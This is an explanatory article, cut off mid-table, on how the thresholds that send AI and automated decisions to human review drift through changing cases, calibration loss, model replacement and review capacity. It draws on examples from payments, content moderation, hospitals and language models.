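# How the criteria that send AI outputs to human review drift, and how to reset them

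## How a system decides which cases a person sees

Many organisations let software settle most of their routine decisions and keep people for the rest. Payment companies screen card purchases this way, and social media companies screen posts. Engineers call the arrangement "human in the loop". Organisations use it mostly because there are too many cases for people to review. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), an account of Facebook's review operation, reports that the largest platforms handle billions of posts a day and that Facebook had thousands of reviewers, so almost everything has to go through without a person looking at it.

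An escalation criterion is the rule or score cut-off that decides which cases go to human review. It is meant to pick out exceptions, which are cases that ought to get human review whether or not the system sends them there. Somebody chooses the criterion to suit the cases, model and reviewers at the time. Drift is when it later stops picking out the right cases, although nobody has decided to change it. Drift can be hard to notice because nobody opens most of the cases that would reveal it.

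### One payment from start to finish

The payments company Stripe, for example, screens card payments for fraud with a product called Radar. According to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, Radar's model uses hundreds of risk factors to give each payment a risk score from 0 to 99. Radar has two default thresholds, which are scores at which its treatment of a payment changes. It blocks payments that score 75 or above and allows those that score below 65. It also allows payments that score in between, but on plans that include a review queue, it adds them to the queue for a person to check. In Stripe's sample records, Radar authorises a payment scored 23, blocks one scored 92 and queues one scored 68 for review.

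By the time the merchant's reviewer opens the payment scored 68, the money has usually moved, according to Stripe's *Review payments*, so review here is a chance to undo the payment. The reviewer can approve the payment, refund it, or refund it and report fraud. The last choice adds the card and the customer's email address to the merchant's block lists and sends the report to Stripe's models as feedback. The verdict therefore settles the payment and also becomes a label, an example with the answer attached, from which later versions of the model learn.

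Meta, which owns Facebook, follows much the same sequence for posts. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a reviewer. An engineer can therefore change the model's predictions without changing the rule that acts on them.

A case that crosses a review threshold counts as escalated, but it only joins a queue and may wait a long time before a person sees it. At Facebook, user reports and classifier flags both create review tasks, which go into queues by language, region and suspected violation, and a formula ranks the tasks within each queue. Meta ranks by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Makhijani and colleagues warn that strict ranking can leave a queue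 entirely unreviewed if its reviewers always have a more important queue to work on.

### What can trigger a review

Stripe's 65 is a score criterion triggered by a high score, but often a low score is the trigger. In the questionnaire for *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a study of AI systems that prescribe drugs, the system halts and hands the case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a set level. The questionnaire also has a question about who should set that level, with answers ranging from the AI company to the clinician who will do the reviewing.

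A fixed rule needs no model. One example in Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* sends every prepaid-card payment above 1,000 US dollars to review. Such rules can still drift, because rising prices push more ordinary purchases above the same limit. Other organisations require review for a whole type of case, whatever the score. According to Meta's March 2026 announcement, *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

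A system can also choose cases at random. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, built several triggers for its document-reading service that a customer could use together. One of them, described in *Use Human Loop Activation Conditions JSON Schema with Amazon Textract*, sends a fixed percentage of forms to a person regardless of the model's confidence. This random sample can include cases where the model is confident but wrong, so it is useful for measuring misses.

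The remaining kind of criterion is the model's own request for help. It is the hardest to inspect because the threshold is inside the model and nobody wrote it down. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* covers an analysis by the AI company Anthropic, which found that its coding agent pauses for clarification more often than people interrupt it.

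DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tried to measure the confidence threshold below which a model passes a case to a human. They gave eight language models decisions taken from real records, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers found a comment toxic. Each model made a prediction, with a note on how accurate predictions of that kind tend to be, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate the case. These choices can be compared with the threshold that minimizes expected cost. If a review costs *c*ₗ and a wrong action costs *c*_w, acting on a prediction with probability *p* of being right has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*_w. Escalation therefore costs less whenever *p* is below 1 − *c*ₗ/*c*_w, which is 75% if a wrong action costs four times as much as a review.

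The models' thresholds for escalating cases differed widely. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju defined a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it escalates half the time, and estimated it with a straight-line fit. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was above 100%, so on the fitted line they would escalate most cases even with perfect accuracy. The spread matters more than the particular numbers, which will not last because these models are small or already dated. An operator who swaps one model for another may also change the escalation criterion without changing any settings.

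In practice, designers combine these triggers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has AI agents escalate to a person if the predicted chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the action would cost more than a set limit.

### Two thresholds, and what slips under the lower one

Stripe's layout, with automatic action at the top, review in the middle and release at the bottom, is a general design. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, set out its mathematics and place it in a line of research on classifiers with a "reject option", which may decline to answer. Let *p* be the probability that a case is positive (a fraud, for instance), and let τₗ and τᵤ be the lower and upper thresholds:

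- if *p* < τₗ, the system treats the case as negative;
- if τₗ ≤ *p* < τᵤ, a person reviews it;
- if *p* ≥ τᵤ, the system treats it as positive.

The expected number of missed positives is then the sum of *p* over all cases below τₗ. This sum can be large even when every score is low. If 50,000 payments each have a 0.2% chance of being fraudulent, about 100 of them will be fraudulent, and if all 50,000 fall below the lower threshold, the system will let those frauds through while working as designed. The upper threshold doesn't affect this sum. Moving it shifts cases between the reviewer and automatic action, which changes how many innocent cases the system acts against.

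Muric and Minton's sum assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, about 10% of cases scored 10% turn out positive. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, drops the assumption about reviewers and gives the review path its own success rate. The system's overall reliability then depends on both which cases people receive and how well they handle them.

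It is easy to get the direction of a threshold wrong. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Lew and colleagues, 2022) describes two moderation set-ups. In the first, which handles posts that users have reported, the system automatically removes posts with a high score for harm and moderators review the rest. In the second, which handles all new posts, those with a high score for harmlessness skip review. Raising the threshold sends more cases to people in both set-ups, whereas raising Stripe's threshold of 65 sends fewer. To know the effect of raising a threshold, a reader therefore needs to know what happens to cases on each side of it.

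*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* examined a Wikipedia tool that highlights edits when their estimated probability of being damaging passes a threshold. Edits just above and just below the threshold are about equally likely to be damaging, but the highlighted ones are more visible to moderators and look worse to them. A small change in the threshold, or in the scores near it, is therefore enough to change how people treat cases that hardly differ.

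### Counting what the criterion catches

Suppose a system handles 100,000 cases a day, of which 1,000 are exceptions. It escalates 2,000 cases, 800 of which are exceptions. Its escalation rate, the share of all cases that it sends to a person, is 2%. Its precision, the share of escalated cases that are exceptions, is 800 out of 2,000, or 40%. Its recall, the share of all exceptions that it escalates, is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The system settles the other 98,000 cases without human review. These cleared cases include 200 missed exceptions.

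The operator can read the escalation rate off a dashboard and calculate precision once the reviewers have finished. The operator can't calculate recall from the reviewed cases alone, because it depends on the total number of exceptions, including the 200 missed ones that nobody reviewed.

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), which tested an AI agent on 60 fraud cases, shows how far precision and recall can differ. The agent got 21 cases wrong, so those 21 are the exceptions. An escalation rule sent two cases to a person, and both were among the agent's errors. The rule therefore had a precision of 100% but a recall of under 10%, and 19 wrong verdicts remained among the 58 cases that the system settled alone. An auditor who checked only the two escalated cases would have found no fault with the rule. The sample is tiny, and the researchers devised the rule after seeing the results, so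 this is weak evidence about fraud agents in general.

A trial at Google had a much better result. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024) ran a language model silently alongside a live queue of user reports. Human raters find about 90% of these reports to be mistaken. From a sample of 2,700 items, the researchers estimated that the model could clear 41.5% of the queue and still send raters 95.1% of the real violations. In round figures, if 1,000 reports contain 100 violations, the model clears 415 reports, including about 5 violations. The researchers could calculate the 95.1% figure only because human raters also judged every item in the sample. Once a filter like this goes live, people no longer judge the items it clears.

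### Four things that can move

When a queue changes over time, at least four different things may have moved.

The cases themselves can change, as when fraudsters take up a new trick or there are fewer of them. The meaning of the score can change too, so that a 68 represents a different risk than it did last year. A score has no fixed meaning. Son and colleagues remark that 0.42 may be a high enough cut-off for one of a moderation system's scores and too low for another. The threshold can change, as when somebody raises it from 65 to 70. The reviewer standard, which is the point at which a human reviewer calls a case a violation, a fraud or an error, can also change. Because reviewers' verdicts become labels for training the next model, a shift in their standard can change that model's scores as well.

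An organisation can change any of the four deliberately. *When Not to Automate* (2026), which proposes a protocol for choosing the jobs that organisations should leave to people, treats thresholds as configuration that an institution "must own and document". A documented change has a date and an owner, and an analyst can compare the figures before and after it, but drift leaves no such record. Meta's announced move to AI-first enforcement is a deliberate change, however large its effects may be. A documented change can still be unwise. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) rules out one kind of deliberate change, relaxing the threshold after seeing the errors on the test data.

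Some changes fall between the two. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* describes a control that blocks additional elevated-risk and high-risk payments when Stripe's software detects an attack, and returns to the default setting afterwards. The merchant chooses to switch the control on, but nobody approves each change it then makes. Radar applies blocking rules before review rules, so during an attack the control will block some payments that a person would otherwise have checked, and the review queue can shrink without any change to the review rule.

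### The same queue in two different worlds

Some months later, the system with 100,000 cases a day escalates 1,500 of them instead of 2,000, and 600 of those are exceptions. The escalation rate has fallen from 2% to 1.5%, and precision is still 40%. A manager might take this for good news, but whether it is depends on how many exceptions there now are. In world A, exceptions have fallen from 1,000 a day to 700. In world B, there are still 1,000 a day, and the criterion catches fewer of them.

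| | At the start | Later, world A | Later, world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Escalated cases | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Rightly escalated | 800 | 600 | 600 |
| Escalation rate | 2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Precision | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Missed exceptions | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| Recall | 80% | 86% | 60% |

Misses have halved in world A and doubled in world B, yet the counts from the queue are identical, so the operator can't tell which world they are in from a falling escalation rate or steady precision. The worlds differ only in the 98,500 cleared cases, where about one in 985 is an exception in world A and about one in 246 in world B. Even this assumes that the reviewers counted the 600 correctly, which they may not have if their standard has changed.

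Meta's *Content actioned* similarly warns that the company's published count of posts it acts on can rise or fall for reasons outside its control. In its example, spammers share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. Meta finds the link and removes the posts, and the count rises sharply because the spam was easy to catch. Afterwards the count may drop sharply, even if detection has improved in the meantime.

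## When inputs or models change and the score loses its meaning

An operator who sets a threshold on a risk score relies on the score keeping its meaning. A 2% cut-off works as intended while about 2% of the cases scored 2% go wrong. If 4% of them go wrong a year later, the cut-off is in effect 4%, although the setting is still 2%. How much this matters depends on why the operator chose 2%.

### The cut-off that costs imply

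Suppose a wrong decision costs 250 dollars and a review costs 5. By the cost rule of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, a person should see every case that is less than 98% likely to be right. A risk score gives the probability of error, *q*, instead, so the cut-off here is 2%, the point at which *q* times the loss equals the cost of review. In general, with a review cost *c* and a loss *L* from each error, the rule is:

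escalate if *q* > *c*/*L*

If the true risk becomes twice the stated risk, a case with a stated risk of 1% has a true risk of 2%, so the cut-off should fall from a stated 2% to a stated 1%. If nobody lowers it, the system keeps clearing cases with a stated risk between 1% and 2%, all of which should be reviewed. A case at a stated 1.5% has a true risk of 3% and an expected loss of 7.50 dollars. Ten thousand such cases would produce about 300 errors costing 75,000 dollars, while reviewing them all would have cost 50,000 dollars. No individual case looks alarming, since 97 in 100 are fine.

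Overstated risk also wastes money, but at most 5 dollars per needless review, while a wrongly cleared case can cost 250 dollars. If the stated risk is twice the true risk, people review cases with a stated risk between 2% and 4% that would have been cheaper to clear. Reviewers see these needless cases and can complain about them, but nobody sees the wrongly cleared ones.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the probabilities always raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. If a model overstates its chance of being right by two percentage points, a threshold of 98% works like one of 96%, and the model acts alone on cases with an error risk of up to 4%. Medical alerts have the same problem. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, a design for bedside monitoring, sets its alert threshold from the costs of false alarms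 and missed deteriorations, and treats calibration drift as the failure that makes this threshold lose its original meaning.

All this assumes a perfect reviewer. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*. If all mistakes are equally serious and review is free, a case should go to the person when the person is more likely than the model to be right. They prove that whatever makes this choice must be calibrated finely enough to identify the cases where each is better, which is a much stronger requirement than having scores that are right on average over all cases. Meeting it becomes impossible when the person relies on information the system can't observe, such as what a doctor knows about a patient after treating them for years.

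### Good on average, wrong at the threshold

Researchers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the predictions into bins by stated probability, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the average stated probability in each bin with the frequency that they actually observe. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b/*N*) × |stated_b − observed_b|

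Here *n*_b is the number of cases in bin *b*, and *N* is the total number of cases. An ECE of 0.05 means stated probabilities are off by five percentage points on average.

Because the ECE weights each group by its share of cases, it is a poor guide when few cases lie near the threshold. Suppose 95,000 cases have a stated risk of 0.5% and 5,000 have a stated risk of 1.5%. The scores are exactly right for the large group, but the small group's true risk is 3%. The ECE is then 0.05 × 0.015, or 0.00075, which is very low. Yet the system clears all 5,000 cases in the small group, and the 150 errors among them cost $37,500, while reviewing all 5,000 cases would have cost $25,000.

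With ten equal-width bins, both groups and the 2% threshold fall in the 0 to 10% bin. If the large group has 400 errors where its scores imply 475, the shortfall of 75 cancels the small group's excess of 75, and the ECE is exactly zero.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, avoid the bins by using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). It rewards honest probabilities, but it is still an average over all cases, so it can hide a local fault too.

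Language models show the same masking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. These estimates averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but were up to 38 points too low on loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. An operator who used the model only for moderation would have found it badly overconfident despite the good average. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports the error in the worst confidence bin as well as the average. For almost all the models tested, the worst bins were those of high or very high confidence, which an escalation rule would let through without review. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with an error below one percentage point in the top bin.

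Calibration also differs from ranking. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, which medical papers often call the c-statistic. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If every score falls to half its proper value, the AUC doesn't change, because the cases stay in the same order. A team that monitors only the AUC can therefore miss a loss of calibration that makes a fixed threshold wrong.

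### Four ways for the cases to change

The standard account of drift starts from Bayes' rule. Write *X* for what the system knows about a case and *Y* for the outcome:

*P*(*Y*|*X*) = *P*(*Y*) × *P*(*X*|*Y*) / *P*(*X*)

The score estimates the probability of the outcome given the inputs. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) lists three things that may change: how common each outcome is, what the cases with each outcome look like, and the probability of the outcome given the inputs. These often change together, but they affect an escalation criterion differently.

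**A new mix of inputs.** If a score is right for every kind of case, an increase in risky cases makes the review queue longer, but the threshold still separates the same risks. Many scores, however, are right only on average over the old mix. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of English posts and 4% of Tagalog posts but gives every post a stated risk of 1.6%. With four English posts to every Tagalog one, the true average is also 1.6%, so the scores look calibrated, and a system with a 2% threshold clears them all without review. When the mix becomes half and half, the true average rises to 2.5%, but the scores don't change. The Tagalog posts should have gone to review from the start because their error rate was already above the threshold, and the new mix only adds more of them.

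*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) found this pattern in text classification. When a single threshold for sending cases to people was set on pooled data from all languages, it was stricter than necessary for well-resourced languages and missed its 90% target for harder ones. Setting a separate threshold for each language met the target in all of them, but the share of cases sent to people then varied widely by language.

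**A new base rate.** Suppose frauds become more common but each fraud looks the same as before. Bayes' rule then gives an exact correction. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence, and the odds for every case get multiplied by the same number:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

If the base rate doubles from 1% to 2% and nothing else changes, the odds for every case rise by a factor of about 2.02. A case with a stated risk of 1% then has a true risk of 2%, as in the cost example above. The ranking of cases stays the same, so the AUC can't be used to detect the change. Medicine has many examples, because base rates differ between hospitals as well as over time. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, on coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease, traced its model's miscalibration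 to the difference in incidence between Suzhou (2.4%) and Fuzhou (9.7%). If nothing else differed between the two groups, every child's odds would be about 4.4 times as high in Fuzhou as in Suzhou.

**The link between input and outcome can change.** The same case then carries a different risk than before. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features*, give the example of fraudsters who turn to a product when it becomes popular. A payment for that product is then riskier than an identical payment was last month. Multiplying every score by the same number can't correct the scores, because some cases have become riskier and others haven't, and the ranking may suffer as well. When Mao and colleagues, who worked on Microsoft's fraud systems, tested a fixed model on data from after its training period, it ranked cases visibly worse than it did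 on data from the training period.

Researchers call a change in the probability of the outcome given the inputs "real" drift, and a change in the inputs that leaves this probability alone "virtual" drift. Žliobaitė argues that the distinction matters little in practice, since a change in the inputs usually alters that probability too. It does matter to an operator in one respect, because under purely virtual drift a longer review queue may be the correct result of the criterion.

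**Adversaries who learn the threshold.** Fraudsters cause these changes on purpose. According to Mao and colleagues, they test a detection system constantly, and once they find a loophole they place many more orders. If a rule sends prepaid-card payments above 1,000 dollars to review, two payments of 600 dollars avoid it. The base rate rises and the link changes at the same time, mostly among cases just below the review threshold. The reviewed cases may look unchanged. The merchant learns of fraud among the cleared cases mostly through chargebacks, where the cardholder disputes the payment, and these can take weeks or months to arrive.

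The speed of the change matters in all four cases. A sudden change shows up as a jump in the size of the review queue. Žliobaitė calls drift "incremental" when its steps are so small that it is visible only over a long period, and notes that early in a gradual change, the new cases are easily mistaken for noise. Some old patterns also return at irregular intervals, so a model that has adapted to their absence can be wrong again.

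### What hospitals have measured

Hospitals are a good place to study drift because they usually learn what happened to a patient whether or not a model flagged the case. In the classic study, *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis and colleagues (2017) built seven regression and machine learning models on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on each of the next nine years. All seven continued to rank patients by risk about equally well, with a c-statistic of about 0.75, but their calibration did not hold up, and all of them overpredicted risk. The overprediction grew year by year for the regression models but stayed small and stable for the random forest and neural network models.

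Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) report in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that the share of patients who developed the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. By the odds formula, that fall alone would mean that a predicted risk of 10% corresponded to a true risk of about 8%. Davis and colleagues found that the changing injury rate was strongly linked to the growing overprediction. Changes in how the predictors related to the outcome were associated with the differences between the methods, so the choice of algorithm partly determined how quickly a threshold became outdated.

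Van Calster and colleagues also describe a larger drift in EuroSCORE, which predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital around the time of heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The model predicted about a third more deaths than occurred at the start of the period and 2.7 times as many at the end. The c-statistic varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. Scores rose because patients were older and recorded as sicker, but anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved, so the same score meant a lower risk of death.

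Recent studies show the same pattern with newer methods. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* froze a model of severe tooth loss in 2016 and applied it to later rounds of a US health survey. By 2024, its AUC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but its ECE had risen fivefold, from 0.007 to 0.035, and it predicted about 27% more cases than occurred. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a thyroid cancer model kept an AUC of nearly 0.90 at a new site but predicted about 63% more cases than were observed there.

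Most of these models overestimated risk, which would send too many cases to a clinician. That is the cheaper mistake in the example with the 5-dollar review, but it would be unwise to assume that models will always err in that direction. When the researchers applied the tooth-loss model to a different national survey without retraining or adjusting it, its AUC was as good as before, but 35% more cases occurred than it predicted.

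A model can also lose calibration because it is useful. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if doctors act on a high predicted risk and prevent the event, outcomes no longer match predictions that assume the model isn't in use. A drop in events among high-risk patients could then mean either that the scores are wrong or that escalation is preventing events.

Drift can also be sudden. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alert threshold stayed at a score of 6. Between the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from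 9% to 21%.

The cancellation of routine operations explains some of this, because it left sicker patients behind and a larger share of them had high scores. But sending healthier patients home can't add alerts, so the 43% rise in alerts must have come from patients who remained or newly arrived. Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been for patients in real danger. Still, hospitals had designed their response to alerts for bacterial sepsis, and that response may not suit COVID-19. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them, even though nobody had changed the criterion that triggered them.

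### Where a language model's confidence comes from

The models in these clinical studies already output a probability, but a large language model outputs text, so an operator who wants to escalate its doubtful answers must first get a confidence score from it. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives formulas for three common methods.

One way to score a model's confidence in an answer is to use its token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each a probability given the text before it. The geometric mean of these probabilities gives a score for the whole answer. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. Another way is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. A third is to ask the same question several times and use the share of answers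 that match the most frequent one, so seven matching answers out of ten give a confidence of 0.7.

Each score measures something slightly different, and none is necessarily the probability that the answer is right. Commercial providers often don't release token probabilities, which leaves the other two methods. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found that repeated sampling gave a better signal than one stated number in most settings, though it requires several model calls per case. Repeated sampling did worse in some tests where the model was usually right, because a few stray answers lowered the confidence score too much.

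Token probabilities are very sensitive to the wording around the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept answers from five open models fixed and changed the text before them. The average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after a prompt that asked for a best guess and its probability. The ranking of the answers by confidence also changed, and the AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.76. An engineer who tidies up a prompt may therefore move a large share of cases across a review threshold without meaning to change escalation.

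Training has a large effect too. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use post-training to teach it to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after post-training on multiple-choice questions. On average, accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1. Qwen3 4B answered more questions correctly after post-training, but its ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.24. OpenAI had earlier reported that post-training reduced calibration in GPT-4, a model long since superseded. The six models also showed what Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call ownership bias. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher, depending on how the researchers asked, when an answer was presented as the model's own than when the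 same answer was presented as the user's. This is a problem for escalation, where a model normally judges its own work.

Scoring is part of the explanation. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give no points for either "I don't know" or a wrong answer, so a guess with a one-in-four chance of being right is always worth making. Experiments on small models suggest that the damage to calibration is avoidable. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), rewarding only correct answers left models the most overconfident, while rewards based on the Brier score left them well calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) restored good calibration in a model that reinforcement learning had made overconfident by training it further on example answers. These experiments don't show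 whether leading developers do anything similar, or whether it works as well in models hundreds of times larger.

Measurements on recent large models are mixed. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90 to 100% confidence in almost every answer, averaging about 98%, and was right on 81 to 83% of the answers in that range. Across models from six laboratories, 120 of 167 wrong answers had a stated confidence above 80%. A rule that escalates answers at 80% or below would have caught at most 28% of the wrong answers.

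*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the newest commercial models' judgments matched their stated confidence more closely than earlier models' did, though a model can be consistent with itself and still be wrong. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 private questions using Brier scores, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored about 0.103, close to the one human volunteer's 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than Google's previous generation and far worse than the 0.1875 a model would get by guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence. Upgrading to a newer model from the same company can therefore improve or worsen calibration.

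More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated its confidence on logic problems before and after solving them. Its expected calibration error rose from 0.34 before to 0.47 after, and its confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. An operator who starts asking for confidence after the work instead of before it is therefore changing the criterion for review.

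### A new model under the old threshold

Providers replace their models every few months, but the threshold usually stays the same. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) shows how much the results of a fixed threshold can change between models. Guo had twenty models review submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, on its official scale from 1 to 4, where 3 and 4 favour acceptance. Given the same papers and prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 82% and Opus 5.5, released seven months later, 12%. Gemini 3.8 Flash favoured accepting 79% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 8%. Human reviewers favoured accepting 31%.

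The main sample had only 24 papers, but on larger random samples the shares still fell by 52 and 53 points, and no paper moved up. Running the same version twice moved zero to five papers across the cutoff, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted didn't close the gap.

The same arithmetic applies to escalation queues, though they differ from peer review. If a company cleared every case that its model rated 3 or higher and sent the rest to people, a swap like this would immediately raise the escalation rate from 18% to 88%. The reverse swap would nearly empty the queue, and a manager might well attribute that to a better model.

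Guo reports that the newer Opus model also wrote harsher critiques, listing a median of 27 weaknesses per paper against the older model's 12. A third model checked a sample of these weaknesses against the papers and found most of them supported for both versions. When it rated the critiques without seeing their scores, it accepted over a third of the papers based on the older model's critiques and 1% based on the newer model's. At least part of the shift therefore comes from applying a cut-off set for the older model to a newer one that finds more faults.

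On a separate set of 57 papers, the two Opus versions still gave fairly similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.73. This suggests that a new threshold could restore much of the old behaviour but not all of it, since two runs of the same version correlated at 0.87 or higher.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) distinguish three ways a score can change between model versions. They had old and new versions of three open models score research proposals under the same prompt. They describe a score as *g*(*w*·*z* + *b*), where *z* is the model's assessment of a proposal on each criterion, *w* is the weights of the criteria, *b* is an offset, and *g* converts the result to the final scale. A change in *b* makes the model stricter or more lenient but keeps the proposals in the same order. A change in *w* reorders them. If *g* flattens, different proposals get the same score.

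| Replacement | Change in average score | Top 30% that changed | Pairs with equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | unclear | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | more lenient | 59% | 86% |

The new Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score but still wrote a specific, sensible rationale for each, so a person reading its comments would have noticed nothing wrong. None of the three models became reliably stricter, so Guo's results don't support a general rule that newer models are harsher.

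The column on the top 30% matters most for an operator. If a system sends the highest-scoring 30% of cases to review, any of these replacements would leave the escalation rate at 30% but change between 37% and 59% of the cases selected. Adjusting the threshold can't restore the original selection, because the cases are now ranked in a different order. Zhang and Yang found that adjusting the new scores with a single conversion curve could correct the average but removed less than 8% of the disagreement over individual proposals.

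Operators don't always choose when a model is replaced. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, examined five version updates through a hosted service. All five changed how severely the model graded, in no consistent direction, and four also measurably changed its agreement with human graders. The model behind a given name on the service could change, so the audit couldn't separate the effects of a new model from those of a change in the software that runs it.

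### Whether models know when to ask

Some AI agents decide for themselves when to consult a person. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this judgment in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or blurred several necessary facts in each, such as how short a "quick" pit stop has to be. An agent could discover the gaps only by working on the task, and could then ask a simulated colleague who knew the answers.

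Four leading models of early 2026 solved 75 to 89% of the tasks within three attempts when they were given all the facts. When facts were missing and the models had to judge for themselves when to ask, they solved 4 to 24%. On database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the gaps, while Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61%. On programming tasks, no model asked about even half of the gaps, and about three quarters of Opus's questions did not address a gap. Newer models may do better, and the test was strict, since an agent had to find every gap in a task to pass. But the same agent with the same tool found very different shares of the gaps in the two kinds of work, so a test in one is weak evidence about the other.

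Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding it for asking relevant questions and for finding the gaps. The model got better at asking questions and at the tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got a similar improvement on their escalation decisions, where the right choice depends on whether accuracy is above or below the cost-based threshold. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error costs four times as much as a review barely changed its choices, from 62% correct to 64%. Letting it also reason at length first raised that to 79%. After training on worked examples of the cost calculation, it made almost no mistakes, even on a kind of decision it hadn't been trained on. But although the trained model could apply the threshold correctly, it couldn't reliably estimate accuracy itself. Without the accuracy note attached to each case, it invented figures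 and its score dropped to about 84%.

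## When review capacity and budgets set the threshold

The cost rule so far escalates a case if its expected loss exceeds the cost of a review, and it assumes every review costs the same. That suits an operator who buys reviews one at a time, but most operators employ a team that can handle a certain number of cases a day. One more case costs almost nothing when the team is idle, but when there is a backlog it makes other cases wait, and some frauds and dangerous posts cause harm before anyone reviews them.

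Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, add this waiting to the rule. Their system gives each case a risk score *s* between 0 and 1 and sends it to a person if the score reaches a threshold, which can change from minute to minute. The system should escalate a case if

expected loss from automating ≥ review fee + cost of lengthening the queue

The last term covers all the later delay that one extra case causes. Wang and Rachev call it a shadow price, meaning a real cost that no one is billed for.

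### How the threshold moves

In their worked example, a case that the system settles alone has an expected loss of 50*s*² in normal operation. During drift the same score carries twice the loss, 100*s*². A review costs 2. If *Q* is the queue cost, the threshold is the score at which the two sides of the rule are equal:

normal operation: *s* = √((2 + *Q*)/50)

drift: *s* = √((2 + *Q*)/100)

| Queue cost *Q* | Threshold, normal | Cases sent to review | Threshold, drift | Cases sent to review |
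|---|---|---|---|---|
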